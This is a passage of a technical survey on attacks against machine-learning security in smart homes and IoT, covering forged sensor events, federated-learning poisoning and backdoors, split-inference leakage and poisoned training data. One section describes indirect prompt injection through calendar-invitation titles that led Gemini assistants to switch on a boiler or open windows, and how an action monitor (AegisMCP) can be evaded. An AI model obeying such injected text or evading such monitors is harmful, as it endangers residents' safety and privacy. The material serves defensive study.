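Physical event verification relies on the traces that real events leave in a room, such as the hum of a motor, the shaking of a door frame or the light from a lamp. The system learns the pattern of sensor readings that normally accompanies each event, called its fingerprint, and rejects a report without that pattern. Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) presented an early system of this kind in *Peeves*. A related article, *Haunted house*, describes a two-week test in an office set up as a smart home, where 48 sensors checked 22 types of event. One of the attackers it considers could change live sensor data at will.

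A fingerprint can be too easy to match if the same thing affects all the sensors it relies on. In an example from Ozmen and colleagues, the fingerprint for "light bulb on" is a high reading from each of two light sensors. If both face the same window, the noon sun could produce those readings, and a forged report that the bulb is on would pass.

Ozmen and colleagues tested two verification systems in smart-home settings with 12 actuators and 16 sensors, and found that 71% of the fingerprints were vulnerable to evasion. They report that their defence made the fingerprints robust against realistic attacks. This study and SHATTER both date from 2023, so the 71% figure does not necessarily apply to current hubs.

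### A forged "door locked" event

A burglar might send a smart-home hub a forged "door locked" event so that the residents go to bed with the front door unlocked. The hub can check the event against a microphone and a vibration sensor on the door, since both pick up the motor of a real lock, which runs for about a second.

Assume that ordinary household noise resembles the motor in 5% of one-second periods, and that vibration does so in 1%. If the two are independent, a forged event at a random moment passes both checks with this probability:

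0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

A third sensor, which detects the metal bolt moving and gives a false match 2% of the time, reduces the chance further. The table shows how many attempts the burglar needs on average and how long they take at one a minute.

| Sensors that must agree | Chance per attempt | Average attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5% | 20 | 20 minutes |
| Sound and vibration | 0.05% | 2,000 | 33 hours |
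| Sound, vibration and bolt | 0.001% | 100,000 | 69 days |

A well-designed hub would raise an alarm long before the 2,000th rejected event. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent, and a slammed door makes both noise and vibration. If half of the misleading sounds come with a misleading vibration, the chance of passing both checks is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, and the burglar needs 40 attempts on average.

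The attacker can also improve his odds by watching the sensor readings and sending the fake event just after someone slams the door. If he controls the microphone, he can make its readings match the event every time, leaving only the other two sensors to protect the door. If he controls all three sensors, the checks provide no protection.

Requiring more sensors to agree also makes the hub reject more genuine events. If each sensor detects a real locking 98% of the time, all three detect it only 94% of the time, so the hub would reject about one real locking in 17. If the hub required only two of the three to agree, it would accept 99.9% of real lockings, but a forged event would pass about once in 600 attempts.

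### Assistants that take text as an instruction

Many assistants now use a language model to turn spoken or typed requests into device commands. The model also receives text that the assistant retrieves. For example, when a user asks about tomorrow's meetings, the assistant gives the model the question and the text of the calendar entries. The model cannot reliably distinguish a request from text provided only as information. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction into text that the assistant will later retrieve, and the model treats it as a request.

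In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants on their own accounts by hiding instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the titles, then switched on the boiler after an ordinary reply from the user. Other invitations made it turn on the lights or open the windows. The study describes 14 scenarios, including spam, email theft and live video streaming of the user.

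Gemini had a safeguard that should have prevented a calendar entry from controlling a boiler. A central model plans each task and calls separate agents for the calendar, the home and other services. These agents cannot start one another, and only their output goes back to the central model. But the calendar agent's output includes event titles, so the instruction hidden in a title reached the central model, which is allowed to start the home agent.

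The attacker needs only the victim's email address, as long as the victim's calendar accepts the invitation. Google lets users restrict invitations to known senders, but this doesn't stop a former partner or a colleague. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of the attack, notes that a question about the calendar doesn't always activate the instruction. Nassi and colleagues show in videos that the attacks can work, but they give no success rates.

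The study instead rates the risks with a method adapted from car security. It scores six factors from 0 to 3, including equipment, expertise and preparation time, and takes the average as the likelihood. By the stated criteria, opening the windows scores (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, which counts as "very likely". The impact is "critical" because someone could photograph the resident at home, and the overall risk is also critical. This likelihood measures how little effort the attack takes, so it can't replace a success rate. Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats are high to critical, although their list gives 10 out of 14, or 71%.

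The study estimates that a combination of defences would lower the likelihood to (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely", and reduce the risk of an attacker opening windows to medium. One more point on any factor would return that risk to high. The scores assume that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors and months of work, but the study did not test this assumption.

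One of these defences runs the request twice, once with the outside text and once without it, and asks the user to confirm if the actions differ. This should catch the boiler attack, but it would also interrupt someone who wants the heating to depend on the calendar. Another prevents the assistant from starting other agents after it has read outside data.

Google received the findings in February 2025 and asked for 90 days to develop and deploy defences before publication. In a June statement for the paper, it said it had added user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers to detect malicious instructions. It also said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations internally, and considered its defences robust against them. The statement contains no figures. Nassi and colleagues say the protections Google had described publicly were either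 ineffective or not yet in use at the time of their study.

Under the rule used here, the Gemini attack belongs to the cloud layer if the model runs in Google's data centres, even though the boiler is in the home. The attack enters through the calendar, occurs in the use phase and harms integrity. If the language model ran on the hub instead, the same attack would belong to the gateway layer, and the household could inspect or replace the model.

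### Monitoring the assistant's actions

Filters that scan text for malicious instructions can miss unfamiliar wording. *AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) instead monitors what the assistant does. It works with assistants that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to find and call outside tools. The detector runs on a small computer in the home and records which tools the assistant calls, which new tool servers it installs and where data goes afterwards, but not the content of the messages.

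Every ten seconds, the detector turns these records into a graph that links the assistant to tools, devices and internet addresses. A neural network scores the links, and the system combines this score with others, such as scores for the length of the chain of calls and whether a connection is new. For example, if an assistant reads a configuration file, summarises it and sends the result to an unknown address, each call is ordinary but the sequence is suspicious.

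Zhan and colleagues set the alarm threshold to limit false positives to 2% of normal sessions. At that setting, AegisMCP caught 55.7% of the attack sessions, compared with 12.7% for a detector that used only traffic measurements and 22.8% for one that used the order of tool calls.

The reported false alarm rate is 0.072 an hour, or fewer than two a day. This is hard to reconcile with the 2% limit, because the test traffic contained tens of thousands of sessions over one or two days, and 2% of those would be about a hundred or more false alarms a day. The actual error rate in the test may have been well below the limit.

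The detection rate is also weak evidence of how well the detector catches attacks on the home's physical devices. The main test covered two kinds of attack: data theft through a chain of tools and the installation of a malicious tool server. Zhan and colleagues tested night-time unlocking, silent filming and alarm suppression separately. They emulated 19 of the 20 devices in software; the other, a camera with a siren, was real. Most of the labels came from simple rules, such as checking whether a newly installed server was then called. Because the detector uses similar clues, the results may be too favourable.

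AegisMCP may detect an attack too late to stop it. Its neural network takes less than a millisecond, but the system first has to collect a window of up to ten seconds of activity, and by then the assistant may have unlocked the door. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows this can also spread the steps over several windows. AegisMCP also can't detect commands that bypass MCP.

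### When the household is the adversary

An eavesdropper outside the home may use a model to infer from encrypted traffic that someone has come in or gone to bed. This invades the household's privacy but doesn't attack any of the home's models. It also isn't privacy inference in the sense used here, because the eavesdropper learns from packets and not from a model's outputs, updates or internal values. If the household disguises its traffic to fool the eavesdropper's model, the household is making the adversarial inputs.

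In the evasion formula from the first section, x is then the home's normal traffic, d is the disguise, and the budget e is the extra bandwidth and delay that the household will accept. In *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage*, Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses d automatically. It can pad, split or slightly delay packets, add dummy traffic, or leave the traffic unchanged.

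The system uses its own model of an eavesdropper to find out which traffic features identify a device. Suppose this model classifies some traffic as coming from a camera with 90% confidence. If replacing the packet sizes with typical ones lowers the confidence to 30%, packet size contributes 0.6 to the leak. If replacing the timing lowers it only to 80%, timing contributes 0.1, and padding is probably a better choice than delay. The system repeats this calculation every ten seconds and applies the result to the next ten seconds of traffic, so it doesn't have to hold traffic back while it calculates.

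Worae and colleagues tested it on recorded traffic from three public datasets, each with six types of device. The table gives the eavesdropper's average macro F1 with up to 10% more bandwidth and 25 milliseconds of delay allowed. A lower score means better protection. A retrained eavesdropper has also been trained on disguised traffic.

| Dataset | No disguise | Disguise | Disguise, eavesdropper retrained | Extra bandwidth |
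|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT-2022 | 0.917 | 0.796 | 0.925 | 7.5% |
| IoT Sentinel | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.791 | 5.4% |
| UNSW | 0.854 | 0.732 | 0.832 | 4.9% |

The disguise adds an average delay of less than a millisecond. It reduces identification by 13% to 23% against an eavesdropper who has not seen it before. A stronger disguise, which uses 10% to 14% more bandwidth, reduces identification by 28% to 44%. If the eavesdropper retrains on disguised traffic, the benefit disappears on CIC-IoT-2022 and mostly disappears on UNSW, but a substantial part remains on IoT Sentinel. New random variations of the same disguise did not help against a retrained eavesdropper.

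Choosing a new disguise every ten seconds did not always protect better than keeping one. On UNSW, the eavesdropper scored 0.792 after retraining against a single fixed disguise, and 0.834 against the adaptive system in the same comparison. If the eavesdropper can also see ports, protocols and addresses, which the system does not hide, the scores after retraining are 0.918, 0.898 and 0.958, close to those without any disguise.

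The test measured whether an eavesdropper could identify a device, not whether they could tell if anyone was at home. Hiding that a device is a camera may make household activity harder to infer, but a burst of traffic at six every evening could reveal a routine even if the device is unidentified. A household that also runs a traffic detector should apply the disguise after the detector examines the packets, because padding and delay would change the detector's measurements too.

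## Attacks on shared training and inference at fog nodes

A detector trained in one home learns only from the attacks that have reached that home. Federated learning lets it learn from attacks seen in many homes without pooling their traffic, which would expose each household's routine. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset of industrial IoT traffic, split among ten simulated sites. Detectors trained on a single site's data had an average macro F1 of 0.536, compared with 0.706 for a detector trained jointly. One site's detector caught 38% of password attacks, and the joint one caught 61%.

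In exchange, every participant gets some influence over a detector that all the others use.

### A training round

Suppose a housing company has five fog nodes, each serving 20 gateways. At the start of a round, a fog node sends the current model to its gateways. Each gateway takes a few gradient steps on its own labelled traffic and returns the new parameters, and the fog node averages them:

w = Σ pₖwₖ

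Here wₖ is the set of parameters from gateway k, and pₖ is that gateway's weight. The weights add up to 1 and are usually proportional to the amount of training data each gateway has, so a gateway with 3,000 of the fog node's 60,000 examples has a weight of 0.05.

After several such rounds, the cloud averages the five fog nodes' models in the same way and sends the result back down. *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes this schedule, with servers at places such as base stations acting as the fog nodes. If each gateway takes 30 gradient steps between fog averages, and the cloud combines the fog models after every fifth average, the slow link to the cloud is used only once every 150 steps.

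If all the gateways hold equal amounts of data, each has 5% of the weight at its fog node and each fog node has 20% of the weight in the cloud, so one gateway contributes 5% × 20% = 1% of the final model. An attacker who takes over a fog node controls 20% without compromising any gateway, because the attacker can then send the cloud any average.

### Corrupting the data, the update or the list of participants

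In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples or labels on a gateway and lets the normal training run on them. In update poisoning, the attacker can submit any numbers as the model update, which is usually much more damaging. In Aljumaily and colleagues' experiment with ten sites, plain averaging still gave a macro F1 of 0.673 when two sites relabelled every class as the next one on the list. The score fell to 0.091 when the two sites instead reversed their honest updates and multiplied them by four.

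Either method can create a backdoor. In the same experiment, the two malicious sites set three minor traffic features to chosen values in half of their attack examples and labelled those examples "normal". The joint detector then let through every attack flow with those values, yet its macro F1 was 0.693, so an operator checking only overall accuracy would probably not have noticed the backdoor.

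The attacker can also add fake participants, which is called a Sybil attack. If a fog node has 20 honest gateways and weights all gateways equally, five invented ones would get 5/25, or 20%, of the weight. If the weights depend on how much data each gateway reports, the attacker may not need invented gateways. The fog node can't check the reported amounts because the data never leave the home, so one of 20 gateways with equal amounts of data can get half the weight by claiming 19 times its real amount.

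A large share of malicious participants is easier to assume in a simulation than to obtain in practice. Controlling 20% of participants means compromising two sites out of ten, but 2,000 homes out of 10,000. The share can greatly change an attack's impact. *XFED* (2026) tested an attack on 10,000 simulated participants with shopping data, 1% of whom took part in each round. Against SignGuard, a defensive averaging rule, the paper's measure of attack impact rose from 22.47 with 5% malicious participants to 73.22 with 20%.

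### How one update can replace the model

A participant with a small weight can make up for it by sending a larger update. Let w be the current model and uₖ = wₖ − w the update from participant k. The new model is:

w′ = w + Σ pₖuₖ

Late in training, honest participants hardly change the model, so their updates are close to zero. The weighted sum is then almost entirely the attacker's term, p·u, where u is the attacker's update and p is its weight. An attacker who wants to shift the model by D submits u = D/p, which moves the average by D plus the weighted sum of the honest updates. That sum is larger early in training, so the attack is less precise then.

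A gateway with 1% of the weight has to submit 100D to control the cloud's model. It has to submit only 20D to control its own fog node's model, which the other 19 homes would use until the next cloud average diluted the shift to 20% of D. A compromised fog node has to submit 5D to control the cloud's model.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced this attack and called it model replacement. One attacker taking part in one training round gave an image classifier a backdoor that worked 100% of the time. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight attackers could create a backdoor that worked half the time, while poisoning the data alone took 400 attackers.

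The attack is easy to spot because its update is 20 or 100 times the normal size. The aggregator can clip updates, shrinking any that are longer than a set limit. If the limit is the length of D, the gateway's 20D shrinks to D and moves the fog node's model by only 5% of D. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes how an attacker can respond to clipping by training the backdoor so that its update stays within the limit even after scaling.

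An attacker who can send poisoned updates over many rounds may not need to scale them up. Aljumaily and colleagues found that clipping cut a backdoor's success rate from 87% to 5% when the malicious sites tripled their updates. When the sites instead sent unscaled updates round after round, the backdoor worked 99% of the time despite the clipping. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) likewise found that multiplying poisoned weights by 5 or 10 raised backdoor success only slightly and made the model less accurate.

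### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average of participants' updates with a rule, such as the median, that a few extreme updates can't move far. If nine of ten equally weighted participants submit 1 for a parameter and an attacker submits −20, the average is (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1, which reverses the direction of training, while the median is still 1.

A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With three dropped at each end, it also gives 1. Krum compares whole updates. It scores each one by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f is the number of suspected attackers, then picks the update with the lowest score. If the defender allows for three attackers, Krum uses five neighbours, so an honest update scores 0 and the attacker's scores 5 × 21² =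 2,205. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, in this case the best seven.

The assumption that honest updates resemble one another fails when participants hold different kinds of data, called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) data. Suppose six homes with ordinary appliances submit 1, and three homes with medical monitors submit 9 because their traffic contains patterns the others lack. If the attacker submits −2, that update is closer to the majority's 1 than the honest 9s are.

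| Rule | Similar homes, attacker at −20 | Different homes, attacker at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of honest updates only | 1 | 3.67 |
| Plain average | −1.1 | 3.1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-Krum | 1 | 0.57 |

In the second case, the plain average comes closest to what the honest homes would have produced. The median and trimmed mean ignore the medical homes entirely. Multi-Krum does worse. It scores the ordinary homes 0, the attacker 45 and the medical homes 192, so it discards three honest updates and keeps the malicious one.

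In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests without any attackers, Multi-Krum accepted 93.5% of the updates from the third of sites with the most typical data, but only 40.7% from the third with the least typical. The average score was slightly lower than with plain averaging (0.690 against 0.706), but the excluded sites tend to be the ones that have seen rare attacks.

Results on images also show that robust rules weaken when participants' data differ. Dang and colleagues cite a test of centred clipping, which limits how much each update can change the model. The test used small colour images in ten classes, and 25% of participants were malicious. Under label flipping, accuracy was 69.80% with similar data and 52.41% with very uneven data. Under an attack that keeps malicious updates within the normal spread, accuracy was 78.53% with similar data and 59.29% with very uneven data. Under sign flipping,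 it was 10% in both cases, no better than guessing.

Averaging updates in small groups before applying the rule, or mixing each update with its nearest neighbours, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Uneven data can also hinder the attacker. Some of the backdoors in *Curse or Redemption?* worked less well as the participants' data differed more, although Dang and colleagues warn against treating that as a general protection.

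### A federated IoT detector under attack

Aljumaily and colleagues' own rule gives the aggregator a standard that doesn't depend on the participants. The aggregator holds a "root set" of 1,500 clean, labelled flows and trains on it each round to get a reference update, r. It accepts a site's update u if two conditions hold:

‖u‖ ≤ 3.5‖r‖ and cos(u, r) ≥ −0.3

The first condition limits the size of an update. The second concerns its direction, measured by the cosine, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Allowing slightly negative values lets in updates from honest sites with unusual traffic.

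The tests used 15 classes of traffic and a neural network with 2,319 parameters. Each of the ten sites held between 6,572 and 38,532 flows, of which 14% to 95% were attack traffic. The table gives averages over ten runs. The adaptive attacker knows the rule and sends the most harmful update the rule will accept. Backdoor success is the share of triggered attack flows that the detector classified as normal when two of the ten sites were malicious.

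| Aggregation | Macro F1, no attack | Macro F1, 20% adaptive attackers | Macro F1, 30% adaptive attackers | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.706 | 0.393 | 0.046 | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 0.649 | 0.597 | 5% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.683 | 0.693 | 40% |
| PVBRF-ID | 0.708 | 0.645 | 0.571 | 100% |
| PVBRF-ID with clipping | 0.697 | 0.665 | 0.641 | 99% |

PVBRF-ID never rejected the adaptive attackers, who designed their updates to pass. It withstood them by limiting the effect of accepted updates. The size limit alone contributed little, since the score with 30% attackers was 0.039 without the direction test.

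The comparison against adaptive attackers favours Multi-Krum, which appears to perform best, because the attack targeted PVBRF-ID's two conditions and did not try to exploit the way Krum measures distance. Multi-Krum's 40% backdoor success rate is an average over runs in which the backdoor worked either fully or hardly at all. Aljumaily and colleagues report five runs of each kind, but that would give about 50%, so the true split was probably four successes and six failures.

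The trimmed mean did best against the backdoor. It dropped the three highest and three lowest values of every parameter and faced only two attackers, so it could discard their values wherever they were the most extreme. No backdoor test used more attackers than the trimmed mean was set up to drop.

One version of PVBRF-ID used the previous round's average as the reference, which avoids having to collect a root set. However, an attacker who shifts the average a little also shifts the reference for the next round. With 20% attackers, this version ended up rejecting 85% of honest updates, and its macro F1 fell to 0.012, lower than with no defence.

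Federated detectors can combine votes instead of parameters. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) had three participants train 100 decision trees each and let all 300 vote. When one participant flipped 60% of its labels, the accuracy of its own trees fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the joint detector stayed at 99.96%. This was a single run on ordinary network traffic rather than IoT data. The result also follows largely from the arithmetic, because even if all 100 poisoned trees are wrong, the majority is wrong only if more than 50 of the 200 honest trees are wrong too. That might happen for an attack that only one honest participant has ever seen.

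Muallem and colleagues suggest that the aggregator could identify the malicious participant by its poor accuracy on a shared test set. This would catch crude label flipping but probably not a backdoor, which leaves accuracy on ordinary traffic almost unchanged.

### Checks at each fog node

If homes differ mainly between regions, each fog node can assess its own gateways by a local standard. In *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026), each fog node had its own root set and weighted each update by how closely the update agreed with a reference trained on that set. The cloud then combined the fog models, using plain averaging in the basic version.

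The FoggyTrust experiments used images, not network traffic. On small colour images, FoggyTrust improved accuracy by over 50% relative to a single central root set under two attacks designed to defeat Krum and the trimmed mean, but it did worse under label flipping. In these tests, each fog node served ten participants who were deliberately given the same dominant class. On wildlife photographs from three African regions, an attack cut the accuracy of the central method from 0.638 to 0.430 and that of FoggyTrust from 0.646 to 0.603. Plain averaging with no defence was more accurate than both, even under attack.

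The local root sets also require more examples in total. Dividing one set of 100 examples among ten fog nodes, instead of giving each node 100, lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 0.963 to 0.788.

FoggyTrust has no defence against a malicious fog node, because nothing checks the fog models before the cloud averages them. The cloud could take the median of the five fog models, which would tolerate two bad ones in the simple case. But honest fog nodes in different regions also send different updates, so the cloud would face the medical-monitor problem again, with only five values to compare.

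### What an update reveals

An aggregator that inspects updates can also learn about the data behind them. In a typical classifier, the last layer adds a number called a bias to the score for each class. One gradient step changes the bias for class c by:

learning rate × (share of class c in the data − average probability the model gives to class c)

Suppose the model gives "scanning" an average probability of 5%, but scans make up 30% of one site's flows. At a learning rate of 0.1, the bias for "scanning" rises by 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.025. The aggregator has the model it sent out, so it can detect the site's unusually high share of scans from the update.

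Aljumaily and colleagues tested this kind of inference by ranking the classes at each site by their changes in bias. This ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The site's most over-represented class was among the attacker's top three guesses 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Whoever runs the aggregator can thus infer which attacks each site suffers. Finer-grained updates may reveal more, since gradient inversion can reconstruct individual training examples. Zaman, Gauravaram and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* that keeping data on the device gives no formal privacy guarantee by itself.

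### Split inference

Fog nodes also share the work of running a model that is too large for a device. In split inference, the camera computes the first layers and the fog node computes the rest:

h = f₁(x), then y = f₂(h)

The camera sends h, a list of intermediate values, instead of the frame x. This saves computation on the camera, but h may still contain enough information to reconstruct x, even though it is not a picture itself. For example, if a frame has two pixels, 0.9 and 0.3, and the first layer outputs their sum and difference, 1.2 and 0.6, then half the sum of the outputs is the first pixel and half their difference is the second.

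Real layers discard some information, which means many frames could produce the same h. The attacker then looks for a frame x′ that makes ‖f₁(x′) − h‖ small and also looks like a real scene. Recent attacks use image generators because they are good at producing realistic scenes. *DRAG* (2025) guides a diffusion model towards images whose intermediate values match h, and *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) uses a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator.

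Training a split model exposes even more, because the fog node receives intermediate values for each example instead of an update that combines many examples. *LightSplit* (2026) describes an attack called UnSplit, in which the server alternates between improving its guess at the input and improving its copy of the device's layers. The server needs to know only the architecture of those layers.

Adding noise to h makes reconstruction harder, but also makes the answer less accurate, as *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) notes. Running more layers on the camera usually removes more detail from h, but uses more of the battery power that the split was meant to save.

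Split inference also gives an attacker who controls the camera's software a new way to evade the model. The attacker can send the fog node any intermediate output h, including one that no real scene would produce, whereas a burglar's adversarial sticker has to work through the camera's lens and under the available light. This is an attack on the fog layer that enters through the device, since the fog node computes the final label.

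### Hiding updates and inspecting them

Secure aggregation lets a fog node learn the sum of the gateways' updates without seeing any single one. In one design, each pair of gateways agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose gateways A, B and C have updates of 1, 1 and −20. A and B agree on 50, A and C on 30, and B and C on 10. If the first gateway in each pair adds the number and the second subtracts it, A sends 81, B sends −39 and C sends −60. The fog node adds these to get −18, the sum of the original updates, but cannot see that C's update was −20.

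- A sends 1 + 50 + 30 = 81
- B sends 1 − 50 + 10 = −39
- C sends −20 − 30 − 10 = −60

The total, −18, is the true sum. But the fog node can't tell that C sent the malicious update, and A's number looks the most extreme. The node also can't compute a median or a Krum score. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded in 2018 that secure aggregation makes model replacement easier, because it stops the server from detecting a malicious update or tracing it to its sender. Dang and colleagues still list this conflict among the main reasons why the benefits of combined defences don't simply add up.

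PVBRF-ID checks each site's update without revealing it. The site splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original and sends one part to each of two servers. The servers run the size and direction tests jointly and learn only whether the update passed. The attack on the sites' class mix did no better than chance with one server's parts, but its correlation returns to 0.81 if the two servers pool their parts.

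A tight limit on update size can leak information through the decision to accept or reject an update. When Aljumaily and colleagues lowered the limit from 3.5 to 1.5 times the reference, the system accepted 82% of updates from typical sites and 34% from atypical ones, so repeated rejections suggested that a site's traffic was unusual.

The protocol used 19 times as much communication as plain averaging, or about 27 times with an estimate for hidden clipping included. With ten sites and such a small model, 19 times is only 1.72 MiB a round, but that might be too much for a radio link to a remote sensor. These figures are partly guesses, because the implementation assumes ideal versions of several cryptographic steps, including the hidden comparison. The protocol also needs two operators who won't collude. An oil company can use its own security centre and a contractor, as Aljumaily and colleagues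 suggest, but a housing company with one server per building would have to find a second operator. If the housing company is already entitled to see its tenants' updates, inspecting them openly with a trimmed mean or multi-Krum is simpler and did at least as well against most attacks in these tests.

### Differential privacy with few participants

Secure aggregation hides the updates but not what the finished model reveals about them. Differential privacy limits that. In the version that protects whole participants, adding or removing one of them can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. The aggregator clips every update to a length C and adds random noise with a standard deviation of zC/m to each parameter of the average, where m is the number of participants and z sets the strength. For T rounds, the accounting that Aljumaily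 and colleagues use works out to:

ε = a + 2√(a × ln(1/δ)), where a = T/(2z²)

With 30 rounds, z = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a is 15 and ε is 41.3. A factor of e^41.3 is nearly a billion billion, which is too large for a useful guarantee. Reducing ε to 1 would require z to be about 27. Macro F1 had already fallen from 0.708 to 0.615 at z = 2, with clipping of both the updates and the average.

Adding noise at z = 1, combined with the same clipping, cut backdoor success from 100% to 15%, while macro F1 fell to 0.680. Aljumaily and colleagues present this as a rule-of-thumb defence, not as privacy protection. The trimmed mean did better, with 5% backdoor success and a macro F1 of 0.690, but it requires access to the updates.

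The poor trade-off comes mainly from having only ten sites, because the noise in the average shrinks as m grows. With about 270 participants, a z of 27 would add no more noise to each parameter than a z of 1 adds with ten. A cloud aggregator that serves thousands of homes could therefore provide a meaningful guarantee with a tolerable loss of accuracy, but a fog node with 20 gateways probably could not.

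## Attacks on cloud intrusion detectors and their training data

A security provider can collect traffic records from all its customers and train one detector on them in the cloud. Unlike a federated aggregator, which combines model updates, the provider can inspect every record. But there may be millions of records, some from devices that attackers control, and a person or a program must label them before most detectors can learn from them.

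### One detector for many sites

*Blockchain-driven machine learning-enabled intrusion-resilient authenticated key agreement protocol* (Karnatak, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of this kind. IoT devices send data to "edge servers", which are fog nodes that pass it to cloud servers. A detector in the cloud checks the traffic from the edge servers for floods, port scans, password guessing and botnet activity. Karnatak and colleagues trained four models built from decision trees on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of traffic from 105 devices. They then tested the models on 50,000 records from CICIoMT2024, a dataset of medical IoT traffic.

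| Model | Accuracy, CICIoT2023 | F1 | Accuracy, CICIoMT2024 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.39% | 0.924 | 92.84% | 0.871 |
| Random forest | 98.13% | 0.910 | 94.12% | 0.889 |
| XGBoost | 97.67% | 0.913 | 93.56% | 0.882 |
| AdaBoost | 93.71% | 0.866 | 88.97% | 0.816 |

Each model's accuracy fell by four to five points on new traffic without any adversarial attack, which is a good reason for a provider to retrain regularly.

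The design's threat model includes an attacker who can read, change and delete messages, and who can steal devices and extract their secrets, but not one who corrupts the training data. The system writes data it has judged legitimate to a blockchain, a shared log that resists later changes. If the detector accepts a false reading from a hijacked camera, the log will preserve it.

### How false records enter the training data

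An attack on the cloud layer can enter through a device. Suppose a provider runs an intrusion detector in the cloud, retrains it every week, and sends customers alerts or new models for their gateways. An attacker who controls a camera at one site makes it send extra traffic. The gateway turns this traffic into flow records and uploads them with the others. The provider labels a sample of the week's records and adds it to the training set. Retraining fits the detector to those labels, and every customer then receives alerts or models from the retrained detector.

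Analysts can label the records behind the alerts they investigate, but they have time for only a small fraction. Fixed rules can label traffic to known malicious addresses. The provider may let the current detector label everything else, so a flow that evades the detector this week becomes a "normal" training example next week. An attacker can exploit this without access to the provider's computers, but changing labels directly requires access, which an insider might have. Muallem and colleagues also mention an attacker tampering with a participant's labelling software through the supply chain.

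A detector with one measurement, connections per minute, shows the effect of false labels. It has 100 normal records that average 10 and 100 attack records that average 50, and it puts the boundary halfway between the averages, at 30. If 25 typical attack records get the label "normal", the normal average becomes:

(100 × 10 + 25 × 50) / 125 = 18

The boundary moves to 34, so an attacker can make 32 connections a minute without setting off an alarm.

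Slow poisoning works without any wrong decision by an analyst. Suppose the detector learns only from traffic it has accepted as normal, and puts the boundary 20 above the average. The attacker keeps sending traffic right at the boundary. If the attacker supplies a share s of the accepted records and honest traffic averages 10, each retraining changes the boundary b to:

new b = 20 + 10(1 − s) + s × b

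The boundary settles at 10 + 20/(1 − s), where s is the attacker's share of the records. An attacker who supplies half the records moves it from 30 to 40, then 45, then 47.5, and eventually close to 50. An attacker who supplies 1% can move it only to about 30.2. Pooling records from many sites therefore protects a shared boundary well. A separate boundary for each device is much easier to move, because an attacker who controls a camera can produce half of its traffic.

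Dunn, Moustafa and Turnbull (2020), in *Robustness Evaluations of Sustainable Machine Learning Models against Data Poisoning Attacks*, use the term "boiling frog attack" for gradually poisoning a detector's training data over several training periods. They cite an experiment by Rubinstein and others on an anomaly detector for network traffic. Adding meaningless traffic to one training period raised the share of missed attacks to 28%, and adding it over several periods raised that share above 70%.

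### Measured losses from poisoned data

In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (April 2026) compared several kinds of poisoning on IoT data. They trained logistic regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting machine and a deep neural network on CICIoT2023, Edge-IIoTset and the botnet traffic dataset N-BaIoT. They then retrained the models after flipping labels, inserting extreme values, making malicious records resemble normal ones, or adding artificial outliers.

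Label flipping did the most damage, cutting accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network lost more accuracy than the two tree-based models. Making malicious records look normal hurt logistic regression and the neural network on CICIoT2023 but had little effect on the other two datasets. Wulnye and colleagues show the poisoned scores only in charts. They also do not give the poisoning rates, so readers cannot tell whether a 40% loss required changing 5% of the labels or half of them.

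Dunn and colleagues flipped 5% to 30% of the labels at random in ToN-IoT and UNSW-NB15, a dataset of ordinary network traffic, and trained four types of model. The table shows the highest accuracy any of the four reached.

| Flipped labels | ToN-IoT | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.99% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| 30% | 69.5% | 68.9% |

Accuracy falls by almost exactly the share of flipped labels. Flipped labels in the test data would produce the same pattern, since even a perfect detector would score 80% if a fifth of the answers it was marked against were wrong. The other published figures point the same way. Accuracy, detection rate (DR) and false positive rate (FPR) together determine what share of the test records carry the label "attack":

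share = (1 − FPR − accuracy) / (1 − FPR − DR)

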